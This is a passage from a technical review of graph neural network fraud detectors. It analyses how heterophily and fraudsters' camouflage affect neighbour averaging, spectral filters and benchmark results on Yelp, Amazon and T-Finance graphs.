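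Looking further into the graph doesn't solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues recommended that GNNs for heterophilous graphs keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours' and also use higher-order neighbourhoods, meaning nodes two or more steps away. If everyone in a two-class graph links only to the other class, the neighbours of a node's neighbours share its label. But with 10% fraud and full camouflage, about 11.1% of the accounts two steps from a fraudster are fraudulent, compared with 9.9% of those two steps from an honest account.

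### When heterophily is harmless

*Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point with an even simpler graph. Blue nodes have the value 0, orange nodes have the value 1, and every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. Edge homophily is therefore zero, but the classes stay perfectly separate after any number of layers because each round of averaging over neighbours swaps the two values.

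Ma and colleagues argue that a GCN can do well if nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhoods and nodes of different classes have different ones. They analysed a random graph with two classes, in which a node links to any node of its own class with probability $p$ and to any node of the other class with probability $q$. Averaging makes a node less likely to be misclassified if its number of neighbours exceeds

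$$\frac{(p+q)^2}{(p-q)^2}$$

If $p$ is nine times $q$, or $q$ nine times $p$, the threshold is 1.56 (the paper prints 1.23), so two neighbours are enough. If $p$ equals $q$, no number of neighbours helps. The formula treats the classes symmetrically, so it does not cover the case where one is rare.

They also tested the idea on Cora, a graph of scientific papers whose edges are citations. Its edge homophily is 0.81, and they gradually lowered it by adding edges between papers on different subjects. The GCN's accuracy first fell and then rose. At an edge homophily of 0.25 it reached 86%, higher than on the original graph. Accuracy recovered only when papers on one subject always got their new neighbours from the same few other subjects. When they added most of the new edges at random, accuracy kept falling.

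A fraudster who reviews popular products for cover adds nearly random edges, because the other reviewers of those products are a fair sample of honest users. Fraudsters could still share a pattern if they all used the same few products or accounts as cover.

Luan, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?*, objected that similar neighbourhoods within a class don't help if another class has the same ones. Ma and colleagues had also required neighbourhoods to differ between classes, but their theorem for general graphs covers only how closely nodes of one class cluster. Luan and colleagues measured both the spread within classes and the distance between them. In their two-class model, averaging multiplies the distance between the class centres by $|2h-1|$, where $h$ is the share of a node's neighbours from its own class. The distance falls to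 zero at $h = 0.5$ and grows again as $h$ drops further. They call this the mid-homophily pitfall, because a medium level of homophily does more damage than a very low one.

For two classes of equal size, the chance level of homophily is 0.5. When fraud is rare, the chance level for a fraudster is the share of fraud in the graph, and the homophily at which averaging does the most harm moves there. On the Amazon graph, a fraud-node homophily of 0.07 is therefore about the worst value for averaging, even though it looks like extreme heterophily. Luan and colleagues examined unequal class sizes only in an appendix, with 500 nodes in one class and 100 in the other. By one of their two measures of separability, averaging became useful over a wider range of homophily, and by the other, over a narrower range. They drew no conclusion.

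Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, allowed any number of classes of any size. They proved that on large, fairly dense graphs, one round of averaging multiplies the gap between two classes by about

$$F = \sqrt{\frac{\bar D}{2}}\;\lVert \hat m_1 - \hat m_2 \rVert$$

$\bar D$ is the number of values in each average, including the node's own, and $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_2$ give the share of each class among those values for the two classes of node. In the worked example the formula gives $a\sqrt{10}$, which reproduces the gaps of 3.16, 0.63 and 0. In their simulation, with five classes and an average of 25 neighbours, a slight change in the pattern of links raised a GCN's accuracy from 59.9% to 89.2%, while a model that ignored the graph scored 71.1%.

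Wang and colleagues also give the share of each class that an error-minimising classifier gets right:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2} + \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{\eta_{\text{own}}}{\eta_{\text{other}}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gap, each $\eta$ is the share of nodes in a class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the worked example, this classifier catches 46% of fraudsters from their own scores. After plain averaging, it catches 81% if half of a fraudster's neighbours are fraudulent, but fewer than 0.1% if edges are random. Accuracy with random edges is still 90%, because the classifier labels almost everyone honest. A lower threshold would catch more fraudsters but not improve the ranking.

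The rare class can therefore lose the most accuracy when the gap narrows. In Wang and colleagues' formula, accuracy on the smaller class always rises as the gap widens, while accuracy on the larger class can fall at first. They write instead that the larger class benefits more from a wider gap and that the smaller one may even lose accuracy, but their formula does not support this.

### When neighbourhoods vary within a class

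The worked example gives every account the average mix of neighbours for its class, and Ma and colleagues make the same simplification in their two-class formula. In practice, some fraudsters have many fraudulent neighbours and others have none. If we draw each neighbour's class independently at random, the number of fraudulent neighbours varies between accounts, which reduces the gap of 3.16 in the first row of the table to about 2.5.

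Larger differences between accounts do more harm. Wang and colleagues proved that random variation in neighbourhoods has the same effect as dividing the average number of neighbours by $1 + r\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the shares and $r$ grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. Suppose the classes are 2 standard deviations apart, as in the example, and the shares vary by 0.1. A user with 740 neighbours then benefits from averaging only as much as a user with 47 neighbours would if the shares did not vary. Adding more neighbours can never raise the benefit above that of 50 neighbours without such variation. The density of the Amazon graph may therefore be much less useful than it looks.

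Such variation seems to be normal. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes real homophilous graphs as having a minority of heterophilous nodes, and heterophilous graphs as having a minority of homophilous ones. *Node-wise Filtering in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports the same pattern in four standard graphs, none of them a fraud graph, and concludes that treating every node the same way may be suboptimal.

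Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection*, analysed a random-graph model with a rare anomalous class. Each node, whether normal or anomalous, tends to link either to its own class (homophilous) or to the other one (heterophilous). They proved that if a detector averages over neighbours for homophilous nodes and emphasises differences from neighbours for heterophilous ones, a linear boundary can separate the classes with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of features grows. The theorem does not show that a detector can tell the two kinds of node apart, which depends on the labels of a node and its neighbours, and the node's own label is what the detector is trying to predict.

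Their tests on real data suggest that the variation matters in at least some graphs. On T-Finance, a graph of financial transactions, they split the anomalous accounts into four groups by homophily and tested four detectors on each group. AUPRC was 59 to 89 points lower (on a scale of 100) for the least homophilous quarter than for the most homophilous. On Yelp the difference was at most 7 points, partly because most detectors did poorly even on the most homophilous reviews.

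### Shared weights and the majority's share of the gradient

So far we have assumed that the classifier uses the averages in the best possible way. A real GNN has to learn how to use them from labelled examples, and when fraud is rare, honest nodes dominate the training error, as in any classifier. *Tackling the Imbalance for GNNs* (2021) argues that graphs make this worse because imbalance also affects the information that neighbours exchange.

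*Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* gives this second effect a more exact form. It starts from a simplified GNN without nonlinear functions,

$$H^{(k)} = \hat A^k X W$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $\hat A$ is the matrix that does the averaging, $k$ is the number of rounds and $W$ holds the weights. The influence of one node on another is the derivative of the second node's representation with respect to the first node's features, in other words how much the representation changes if those features change slightly. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, every neighbour has the same influence, which is $W$ after rescaling. A node with $m$ benign and $n$ fraudulent neighbours therefore receives a total influence of

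$$mW + nW = (m+n)W \approx mW$$

because $m$ is much larger than $n$. The argument is that benign neighbours then dominate the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust $W$, and that the model learns little about fraudulent ones. The proposed remedy is to use two sets of weights, so that the total becomes $mW_1 + nW_2$ and the model can adjust the two kinds of neighbour separately.

The step from influence to gradient is plausible, but the analysis does not prove it. The derivative measures how sensitive one node's representation is to another node's features, while the training gradient also depends on the size of the model's errors and the content of the features. In the worked example, benign neighbours outnumber fraudulent ones, but their scores average 0 and add only noise. Fraudulent neighbours' scores average 2, and a shared weight still passes that signal on, so using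 one set of weights loses nothing.

Using separate weights for fraudulent and honest neighbours helps when the same feature should count differently depending on who has it. A long history of five-star reviews, for example, might be a warning sign in a known fraudster and mean nothing in an honest neighbour. Separate weights also let a model count the known fraudsters among the neighbours, even if their features look ordinary. Choosing the weights requires labels, which many neighbours lack. PMP, the detector built on this idea, gives unlabelled neighbours a blend of the two sets.

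No choice of weights can help if an account's neighbours carry no information about its class. Under random wiring, fraudsters and honest accounts have the same mix of neighbours on average, so no detector can exceed the gap of 2.00 in the table, even if it knows every neighbour's label. This limit depends on the example's assumption that accounts resemble their neighbours only through their class. On a real review site, reviews of the same restaurant have a lot in common whether or not they are genuine, so a fake one might stand out from its neighbours even if fake reviews were scattered over restaurants at random.

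### Averaging as a low-pass filter

Spectral theory describes this kind of comparison. It treats a feature as a signal on the graph and splits it into components of different frequency. A low-frequency component changes little from a node to its neighbours, and a high-frequency one changes a lot. The usual measure of how much a feature varies along edges is

$$\frac{x^\top L x}{x^\top x} = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in E}(x_u - x_v)^2}{\sum_v x_v^2}$$

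Here $x$ lists every node's value for one feature. $L$ is the graph Laplacian, the matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. The ratio is zero if every node has the same value, and it grows as neighbours differ more.

If the Laplacian also corrects for the number of neighbours, frequencies run from 0 to 2, and averaging over neighbours multiplies a component of frequency $\lambda$ by $1-\lambda$. Averaging keeps components with frequencies near 0, nearly removes those near 1, and keeps those near 2 but reverses their sign, as in Ma and colleagues' blue and orange graph. Researchers therefore call it a low-pass filter, although it also lets the highest frequencies through.

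In the worked example, the difference between the classes has a frequency of 0.56 if half of a fraudster's neighbours are fraudulent, exactly 1 under random wiring, and 1.11 if none of them are. Because fraud is rare, even perfect relation camouflage moves the signal only slightly past 1, the frequency that averaging deletes. With two classes of equal size, the frequency could reach 2.

The opposite operation, a high-pass filter, subtracts the neighbours' mean from a node's own value. In the last row of the table, this is the best way to combine the two numbers and gives the full gap of 2.11. If half of a fraudster's neighbours are fraudulent, it works poorly, reducing the gap to about 1.05. Luan and colleagues likewise found that a high-pass filter works best at low to medium homophily in their model.

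### Right-shift

In *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed that anomalies move a feature's energy, meaning its squared magnitude, from low frequencies to high ones. They call this right-shift, and it motivated their detector, BWGNN, whose filters respond to selected bands of frequencies.

Their proof assumes that all nodes draw their values independently from the same normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They treat the ratio $\sigma/|\mu|$ as the degree of anomaly, because adding more anomalies, or more extreme ones, usually increases it. As the ratio grows, the expected share of energy at low frequencies falls (strictly, the expected value of its inverse rises). This happens because the mean is the same at every node and so has frequency zero, while independent variation spreads over all frequencies.

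In this setup every node follows the same distribution, so there are no distinct fraudsters, and it doesn't matter who links to whom. The link between anomalies and $\sigma/|\mu|$ also has exceptions. Suppose honest accounts average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, everyone has the same number of neighbours and wiring is random. The ratio $x^\top L x / x^\top x$, with the corrected Laplacian, is then 0.50. If one account in ten becomes a fraudster with an average of −1, the ratio rises to 0.68. If the fraudsters instead average 3, which is just as far from the honest average, it falls slightly to 0.49. In Tang and colleagues' main simulations, the anomalies have the same mean as normal nodes and a larger spread, which always raises the ratio.

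They also tested the idea on four real graphs. For each feature, they computed the measure on the whole graph, with all anomalies removed, and with the same number of random nodes removed instead. The table gives the average change over all features and the largest fall for any single feature when they removed the anomalies. T-Social is a social network.

| Graph | Share of anomalies | Anomalies removed | Random nodes removed | Largest fall for one feature |
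|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.87% | −0.59% | +0.15% | −4.19% |
| Yelp | 14.53% | −1.61% | −0.04% | −15.4% |
| T-Finance | 4.58% | −0.34% | +0.09% | −0.92% |
| T-Social | 3.01% | −5.36% | +0.08% | −13.2% |

Removing anomalies lowers the measure in all four graphs, while removing random nodes hardly changes it. The effect is small on three of the graphs. In Yelp, removing the anomalies takes out one review in seven, but the average changes by 1.61%, and nearly a third of that comes from one of the 32 features. Tang and colleagues report the largest fall for each graph but not the largest rise, so some features may have moved the other way.

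They also compared the whole distribution of energy for one Amazon feature and found less energy between frequencies 0.8 and 1.2 without the anomalies. In the worked example, a rare class whose links are close to random falls in this range, where plain averaging removes most of the signal.

### Left-shift and camouflage

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection*, found that some anomalies shift a graph's spectral energy towards low frequencies rather than high ones. They generated a graph of 1,000 nodes with normally distributed features, then turned a share of the nodes into anomalies by replacing each one's value with the average of its neighbours. The energy moved further towards low frequencies as that share rose from 0 to 50%. They call this left-shift and offer it as a model of feature camouflage. Their real-world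 example is paid reviewers who all give high ratings, which makes a site's ratings more uniform.

On Yelp they compared the energy around fraudulent and legitimate reviews, one feature at a time. They report in their introduction that fraudulent reviews have lower energy in 26 of the 32 features, but later they say half. By either count, right-shift does not describe a large part of the Yelp data. This need not contradict the result of Tang and colleagues, who measured the whole graph and averaged over features, so large changes in a few features can outweigh small changes in many. Nobody has shown that camouflage causes the pattern on Yelp. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest, many near-identical fake reviews would also produce it, without anyone trying to resemble honest reviewers.

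If fraudsters imitate their neighbours, a detector that looks only for high frequencies will miss them. But an account that matches its neighbours' average too closely is also unusual, because honest accounts vary. In the worked example, the squared difference between two honest accounts' scores averages 2. An account whose score equals the mean of its nine neighbours has an average squared difference of only 0.89 from them, and this smoothness makes it detectable. A fraudster who copied a typical honest account instead of the average would differ from honest neighbours by the usual 2 and would not shift energy towards high or low frequencies.

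Relation camouflage has the opposite effect. A fraudster in the example that keeps its original score differs from an honest neighbour by 6 on average and from another fraudster by 2. If it replaces its fraudulent neighbours with honest ones, its average difference rises from 4 to 6. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also state that relation camouflage tends to raise the ratio, though the result they cite from Tang and colleagues concerns how a feature is spread over the whole graph, not how a node chooses its neighbours. A fraudster that only adds honest links is therefore easier to spot for a detector that compares it with its neighbours, and harder to spot for one that averages over them. If it also copies typical honest values, neither kind of detector can use that feature.

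The tests of left-shift as an input to a detector are harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and colleagues define left-shift energy as 2 minus right-shift energy, so the two measures contain exactly the same information. On Yelp, a model using either one alone reached nearly the same AUPRC, 55.7 and 56.2. The full model, which decides for each node and feature which of the two to use, reached 66.3. Since it makes that decision from the raw features, part of the gain may come from those. An equal mix of the two measures is always 1, whatever the data, and on Yelp it scored 14.8, about what a random ranking would get. (On Amazon the equal mix scored 45.7, well above chance, which the definition alone does not explain.)

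### What the models leave out

Most of these results assume that features are independent once the classes are known. In theory, averaging should help if the factor $F$ exceeds about 1. After testing their formula on eight real graphs, Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold of around 0.2 for real data, because connected nodes have correlated features. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph with several classes, $F$ was at most 0.41, but adding the graph raised accuracy from 36.6% to 60.7%. The break-even homophily of 0.32 in the worked example is not a rule for real fraud graphs either.

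The limit that imbalance puts on honest neighbourhoods assumes that fraudsters and honest users have similar numbers of links. It actually depends on the fraudsters' share of all link ends. If fraudsters are one account in ten but each has nine times as many links as an honest account, they hold half of all link ends. Complete heterophily would then give every honest account only fraudulent neighbours, as in the blue and orange graph. An account that reviews hundreds of products may be closer to this case than to the example, and its number of links would itself be a signal.

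All of these models also assume the labels are correct. In practice, undetected fraudsters are labelled honest in the training data, so the detector learns to treat neighbourhoods like theirs as normal.

The models also leave out most of what an adversary can do. Both Tang and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that all edges can be trusted, which rules out relation camouflage. The random-graph models allow fraudsters to link mainly to honest accounts, but they treat this as a fixed property of the whole class, which the detector can learn during training. A single fraudster who adds links to honest accounts after training no longer fits that pattern, and the gaps in the table do not apply to that fraudster.

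## Model experiments on heterophily: filtering, separating or re-weighting neighbours

If averaging over mixed neighbours hides fraud, a detector that uses neighbours differently should recover the lost accuracy. Researchers have proposed many such detectors since 2020, but each is a clean test of this explanation only if it changes nothing else, and few meet that condition. Most also preserve the node's own features or handle each kind of edge separately, and these two changes seem to bring most of the gain on the standard graphs.

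On Yelp, GraphSAGE, a general-purpose design from 2017, does better than some detectors built for fraud. Partly for this reason, measured results are less tidy than the usual view, in which a standard network loses accuracy as homophily falls while a design made for heterophily holds steady. Bahi illustrates that view with two curves that are not based on data. The scores below are AUROC on a scale of 100 unless stated otherwise.

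### Keeping only similar neighbours

CARE-GNN, which Dou and colleagues published in 2020, discards the neighbours that look least like the node in question. For each node it does the following:

1. A small neural network computes a score from the node's own representation, without using the graph. Dou and colleagues train this network directly on the fraud labels.
2. Within each relation, such as "same author", the detector ranks the neighbours by how close their scores are to the node's own score, and keeps the top share $p$.
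3. It averages the neighbours it has kept in each relation.
4. It multiplies each relation's average by that relation's $p$ and adds the results to the node's own representation.

The distance between a node $v$ and its neighbour $u$ is

$$D(v,u) = \big|\tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(h_v)) - \tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(h_u))\big|$$

where MLP (multilayer perceptron) stands for the small network and $\tanh$ squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1. Dou and colleagues wanted a measure trained on labels because ordinary measures of similarity cannot pick out fake reviews that even people fail to recognise.

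A reward rule sets $p$, the share of neighbours selected, during training. $p$ starts at 0.5 and changes by 0.02 after each pass through the data. It goes up if the average distance to the selected neighbours has not increased since the last pass, and down otherwise. The rule stops when increases and decreases in $p$ have nearly balanced over ten passes. Dou and colleagues compute the average distance from fraud nodes only and apply the resulting $p$ to all nodes.

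This rule adjusts the share $p$ according to the average distance, not according to how much fraud is detected. Lowering $p$ drops the least similar neighbours, so the average distance falls and the rule raises $p$. The distance then rises, and the rule lowers $p$ again. If the scores stayed fixed, $p$ would hover around its starting value of 0.5 until the stopping condition ended the process. It drifts away only because training keeps changing the scores. Dou and colleagues report that the shares settled at different values in different relations. They explain this as the rule having found the optimum, but the changing scores would explain it equally well.

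With 40% of the nodes used for training, CARE-GNN scored 75.70 on Yelp, against 52.47 for GCN and 54.00 for GraphSAGE. On Amazon it scored 89.73, against 74.34 and 75.27. Dou and colleagues also compared the adaptive shares with always keeping half the neighbours and always keeping all of them. The adaptive version learned faster and did better, with steadier scores during training. This comparison isolates the effect of filtering, but they report it only as training curves, without final scores.

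The much larger gap between CARE-GNN and GCN reflects several changes. GCN and GraphSAGE ran on one merged graph, while CARE-GNN kept the three relations separate. Separating the relations was not enough on its own, since RGCN also did so and scored only 53.38 on Yelp. Nearly all the older networks scored between 50 and 57 there, close to guessing.

The comparison lacks a final score for a model that ignores the graph, but two later papers report one. Tang and colleagues, who proposed BWGNN in 2022, and Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Heterophily in Graph Anomaly Detection*, each trained an MLP on the node features alone and ran CARE-GNN again. The table gives the Yelp score followed by the Amazon score.

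| Detector | Dou and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only (MLP) | – | 66.52 / 89.80 | 73.66 / 90.82 |
| GCN | 52.47 / 74.34 | 56.51 / 83.49 | 54.13 / 50.83 |
| GraphSAGE | 54.00 / 75.27 | 78.31 / 86.95 | – |
| CARE-GNN | 75.70 / 89.73 | 76.19 / 90.53 | 73.00 / 88.32 |
| BWGNN, relations merged | – | 84.03 / 98.06 | 82.55 / 93.95 |
| BWGNN, relations separate | – | 90.54 / 97.42 | 89.67 / 97.06 |

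On Amazon, CARE-GNN does about as well as the MLP, so its filter recovered the performance lost by averaging neighbours but added little beyond that. On Yelp, the result depends on which paper's MLP is the baseline. CARE-GNN beats one by ten points and falls just short of the other.

The worked example from the theory section suggests why a filter might do no better than a node's own features alone. Suppose a fraudster and an honest user both have a repetitiveness score of 2, and links form at random. Their neighbours come from the same population, so the filter picks the same sort of neighbour for both, and averaging those neighbours doesn't help identify the fraudster. When links are random, filtering can only keep a node's own score from being diluted.

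One relation in the Yelp graph is informative, because reviews by the same author usually share a label. During training, Dou and colleagues' full detector did better than its own similarity network on Yelp but not on Amazon, so neighbours seem to have contributed something on Yelp.

### Deleting edges between fraudulent and honest nodes

Gao and colleagues' detector, GHRN, removes edges from the graph. To justify this, they used the true labels in an experiment to delete a growing share of the edges between classes. Accuracy rose with the share deleted on both Yelp and T-Finance (the graph of financial transactions). They concluded that such edges are useless or even harmful in anomaly detection.

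The experiment overstates the harm because the deletions reveal the labels. In the worked example with random wiring, plain averaging has an AUROC of 0.67, and no detector can exceed 0.92. If we delete every mixed edge, each account's average contains only scores from its own class, and the AUROC of plain averaging rises to 0.99. It can exceed the limit of 0.92 because choosing which edges to delete requires knowing the labels.

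A real detector has to guess which edges to delete. GHRN does so in four steps. A first model gives every node a predicted fraud probability $p_v$. GHRN subtracts from it the average over the node's neighbourhood, including the node itself, and multiplies the results at the two ends of each edge:

$$s_v = p_v - \frac{1}{d_v+1}\Big(p_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} p_u\Big), \qquad e_{uv} = 2\,s_u s_v$$

Here $d_v$ is the number of neighbours. GHRN then removes the edges with the lowest $e_{uv}$ and trains the detector on what is left.

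Suppose a fraudster with a predicted probability of 0.7 has nine honest neighbours at 0.1. The fraudster's $s$ is 0.54. An honest neighbour whose other eight neighbours are also at 0.1 has an $s$ of −0.06, because the fraudster raises the average of the honest account's neighbourhood. The product of the two values is negative, so the edge is a candidate for removal. For two such honest accounts, the product would be small and positive.

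The method tolerates some mistakes by the first model. If the fraudster's predicted probability were only 0.3, a cutoff of 0.5 would label it honest, but it would still stand out from neighbours at 0.1 and its edges would still have negative products. The method fails when the first model gives the fraudster the same score as its neighbours, since the product is then zero. GHRN therefore helps least with the best-hidden fraudsters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the quality of the predictions.

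They added the pruning step to several existing detectors. With BWGNN on the merged graphs, it raised the score from 82.55 to 86.31 on Yelp and from 93.95 to 96.09 on Amazon. The gain was smaller when BWGNN kept the relations separate, at 1.1 points on Yelp and 0.2 on Amazon. On T-Finance and the social network T-Social, it was at most 0.1. The AUROC of another fraud detector, PC-GNN, fell slightly on Amazon, from 95.55 to 95.19, although the paper's text describes a consistent improvement.

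Gao and colleagues also compared GHRN with DropEdge, which deletes edges at random, and AdaEdge, which deletes them according to how similar the nodes they connect are. On T-Social, GHRN scored 96.37, DropEdge 84.95 and AdaEdge 84.07. But BWGNN scored 96.30 there without any pruning, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether choosing edges well is better than keeping them all.

The best share of edges to delete was about 10% on Yelp, where 23% of edges join a fraudulent review to a legitimate one. Deleting more lowered accuracy, presumably because the method started to remove useful edges as well. On T-Social the best share was about 1.5%, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why such a small share worked best on a graph with high heterophily.

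### Using unlike neighbours instead of discarding them

A fraudulent node's honest neighbours can still be informative if the model treats them as a contrast. H2-FDetector (2022) keeps all the neighbours but learns from labelled nodes to distinguish edges between nodes of the same class from edges between nodes of different classes. According to Gao and colleagues, it then aggregates the two kinds by different rules.

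This would greatly improve detection if the model could classify edges perfectly. In the worked example, each neighbour would then be as informative as the account's own score, because a low score for a neighbour across a "mixed" edge would point to fraud by the account. With nine neighbours, the gap between the classes would grow from 2 to $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3, however the fraudsters were linked. But whether an edge is mixed depends on the labels of its two ends, which the detector is trying to predict. If accounts are linked at random and the model has only their features, classifying the edges gives it no new information.

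Detectors of fake social-media accounts use the same two approaches. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes BothH, which learns how strongly each type of account should influence each other type, and BECE, which estimates how reliable each edge is and removes the unreliable ones.

Spectral detectors avoid classifying edges. They compute several combinations of a node and its surroundings and let training decide which to use. Tang and colleagues designed BWGNN after observing right-shift, the tendency of anomalies to add high-frequency variation to a graph. An MLP first transforms the features, and then several filters work on the result in parallel:

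$$W_{p,q} = \frac{(L/2)^p\,(I - L/2)^q}{2B(p+1,\,q+1)}, \qquad p + q = C$$

$L$ is the normalised graph Laplacian, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $B$ scales each filter. $C$ sets how many steps into the graph the filters reach. A second MLP computes the probability of fraud from all the filter outputs.

For Yelp, Amazon and T-Finance, Tang and colleagues set $C = 2$, which gives three filters. If every node has the same number of neighbours, the first filter averages a node with its neighbours, twice. The second subtracts the average two steps away from the node's own value. The third subtracts the neighbours' average from the node's value, twice. The filters respond most strongly at frequencies 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Under random wiring, the difference between the classes is at frequency 1, where the second filter is strongest.

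The three filters also add up to a constant:

$$W_{0,2} + W_{1,1} + W_{2,0} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,I$$

A model that receives the three outputs concatenated can therefore recover the node's own transformed features exactly by adding them. Right-shift motivated BWGNN, but part of its advantage over GCN may come from keeping the node's own features intact.

The comparison with ChebyNet comes closest to an ablation of BWGNN's filters. ChebyNet is an older network that also combines powers of the Laplacian but learns the shape of its filter freely. With 40% training data, BWGNN scored 84.03 to ChebyNet's 78.19 on the merged Yelp graph, and 95.20 to 85.52 on T-Social. With 1% training data on Yelp, ChebyNet was slightly ahead, 73.48 to 72.01. The specific shape of BWGNN's filters seems to help when there are enough labels.

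BWGNN gained more on Yelp when it filtered each relation separately and kept the largest value, which raised its score from 84.03 to 90.54. The few same-author edges are the most informative ones on Yelp, but they are hard to distinguish from the rest in the merged graph. On Amazon, where no relation is nearly so informative, separating the relations lowered the score slightly, from 98.06 to 97.42. The gain on Yelp therefore comes from undoing the defender's merging of the edges, and it would exist even if no fraudster tried to hide.

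Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph-Based Fraud Detection in Sight of Heterophily and Spectrum*, disagree with Gao and colleagues' view that mixed edges are only harmful. They argue that the effect of removing these edges depends on which filter the model uses. Their detector, SEC-GFD, uses BWGNN's filters plus others that pass only high frequencies. It is also trained to make honest nodes resemble their surroundings in the graph and fraudulent nodes differ from them.

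The added filters give the model little that is new. BWGNN's filters already span every combination of powers of $L$ up to $C$, so a model that receives them side by side can build the added ones itself, though including them may make the right combination easier to learn. The worked example supports Xu and colleagues. With separate ego features, a fraudster with only honest neighbours is slightly easier to detect than one with random neighbours, so deleting those neighbours would lose a little information.

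### Separate weights, and the strength of GraphSAGE

PMP, the detector in *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection*, leaves the edges unchanged and uses separate weights for fraudulent and benign neighbours to stop the benign majority from dominating the gradient. The full version also adapts the weights to the receiving node.

The ablation on Yelp starts from GraphSAGE, which scores 89.38. Partitioning the neighbours raises this to 93.15, and the full design reaches 93.97. GCN scores 59.83 in the same table. Partitioning adds 3.8 points, a substantial gain at this level, but GraphSAGE alone accounts for 30 points of the full design's 34-point lead over GCN.

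The gain from partitioning could come from its effect on the gradients or from the known labels of a node's neighbours, which PMP uses and GraphSAGE does not take as input. Those labels are valuable in themselves on Yelp, because one labelled review is strong evidence about the next by the same author. A fair test of the gradient argument would give GraphSAGE the same labels as an extra feature and measure how much of the 3.8-point gain remained.

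GraphSAGE's own score also needs explaining, because it was 54.00 in Dou and colleagues' experiments, 78.31 in Tang and colleagues' and 89.38 in the PMP paper, on graphs built from the same reviews. GCN's score stayed between 52 and 60. GraphSAGE's two higher scores are above CARE-GNN's published 75.70, and the highest is close to BWGNN's 90.54.

Much of this comes from GraphSAGE's design, which keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features. Training can give that average a negative weight, which turns the model into a high-pass filter. With a positive weight the model smooths, and with a weight of zero it ignores the graph. GraphSAGE can therefore adapt to homophily, heterophily or random wiring without a special module. It can also learn that a review is unusual for its restaurant, a signal that GCN blurs. In Tang and colleagues' results on Yelp, GCN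 scores below the features-only MLP and GraphSAGE scores above it, as expected from the worked example.

GraphSAGE's design does not explain why its score differs by 35 points between papers. Dou and colleagues used one layer, merged all relations into one graph, and put equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate reviews in every batch. Tang and colleagues also used the merged graph for general-purpose networks, and trained for 100 passes. Any of these training differences may matter, but none of these papers varies them one at a time. A specialised detector's lead over GraphSAGE can evidently depend as much on how carefully GraphSAGE was trained as on the specialised module.

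GraphSAGE does poorly on T-Finance, where Tang and colleagues report 67.12 for it and 87.15 for the MLP. Since GraphSAGE could have matched the MLP by ignoring its neighbours, the 20-point gap suggests that training went badly, not that the graph was misleading. On T-Social the features alone are nearly useless (56.96), and GCN, despite its reputation for failing on fraud graphs, scores 87.35 against 70.80 for GraphSAGE. Tests on Yelp and Amazon alone would not have shown this strength of GCN. Averaging over neighbours helps when a node's own features carry little information and its neighbours' features carry more.

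### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors mostly combine the older remedies. *Addressing Noise and Stochasticity in Fraud Detection for Service Networks* (2025) argues that earlier spectral detectors let noise from mixed edges into their filters and lost what was specific to each frequency when they merged the results. Its detector, SGNN-IB, splits the graph into a homophilic and a heterophilic part and then filters each for signals at different frequencies. *Addressing Graph Anomaly Detection via Causal Edge Separation and Spectrum* (2025) also separates the two kinds of edge and works with the spectrum. Like H2-FDetector, both detectors need much of the information they are meant to produce in order to sort the edges correctly.

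DPF-GFD, the model in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering* (2026), adds a second graph that links nodes with similar representations. One of the model's two paths is meant to detect structural anomalies. The other applies a low-pass filter to the similarity graph, which averages each node with others that resemble it. This smoothing therefore does not rely on the original edges, which may be camouflage. The model's designers tested it on four financial datasets, a useful change from Yelp and Amazon.

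Like CARE-GNN's filter, the similarity graph protects against misleading edges by relying more on features. In the worked example, where each account has a single score, an honest user with a score of 2 would be linked to fraudsters and a fraudster with a score of 0 to honest users. Averaging over those neighbours reproduces the score the account already had. The similarity graph can help only if there are many features and the distances between nodes reflect patterns that a plain classifier misses.

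Liu, Zheng and colleagues shifted attention from the average node to differences between nodes, and measured steep losses in performance on the least homophilous accounts in T-Finance. A single AUROC can hide these losses because a detector can score well overall by finding the fraudsters who cluster together. Their detector, like the left-shift model of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, varies its treatment from node to node.

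Other recent work detects fraud without labels. *A Label-Free Heterophily-Guided Approach* (2025) argues that earlier unsupervised detectors had been shown to work mainly on artificial anomalies, such as unusually dense groups of nodes, which are easy to find. Real fraudsters, by contrast, add links to benign users. The paper guides detection with a measure of heterophily that does not require labels. According to *CAMERA* (2026), older unsupervised methods repeatedly guessed the labels and pruned edges based on those guesses.

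CAMERA deals with graphs in which each node carries a text and fraudsters disguise what they write. Dou and colleagues described this feature camouflage in 2020, but CAMERA has no labels to learn from. This setting is harder than the one in which the older detectors were tested, and probably more realistic for a new platform with no history of confirmed fraud.

### Baselines, reused graphs and random splits

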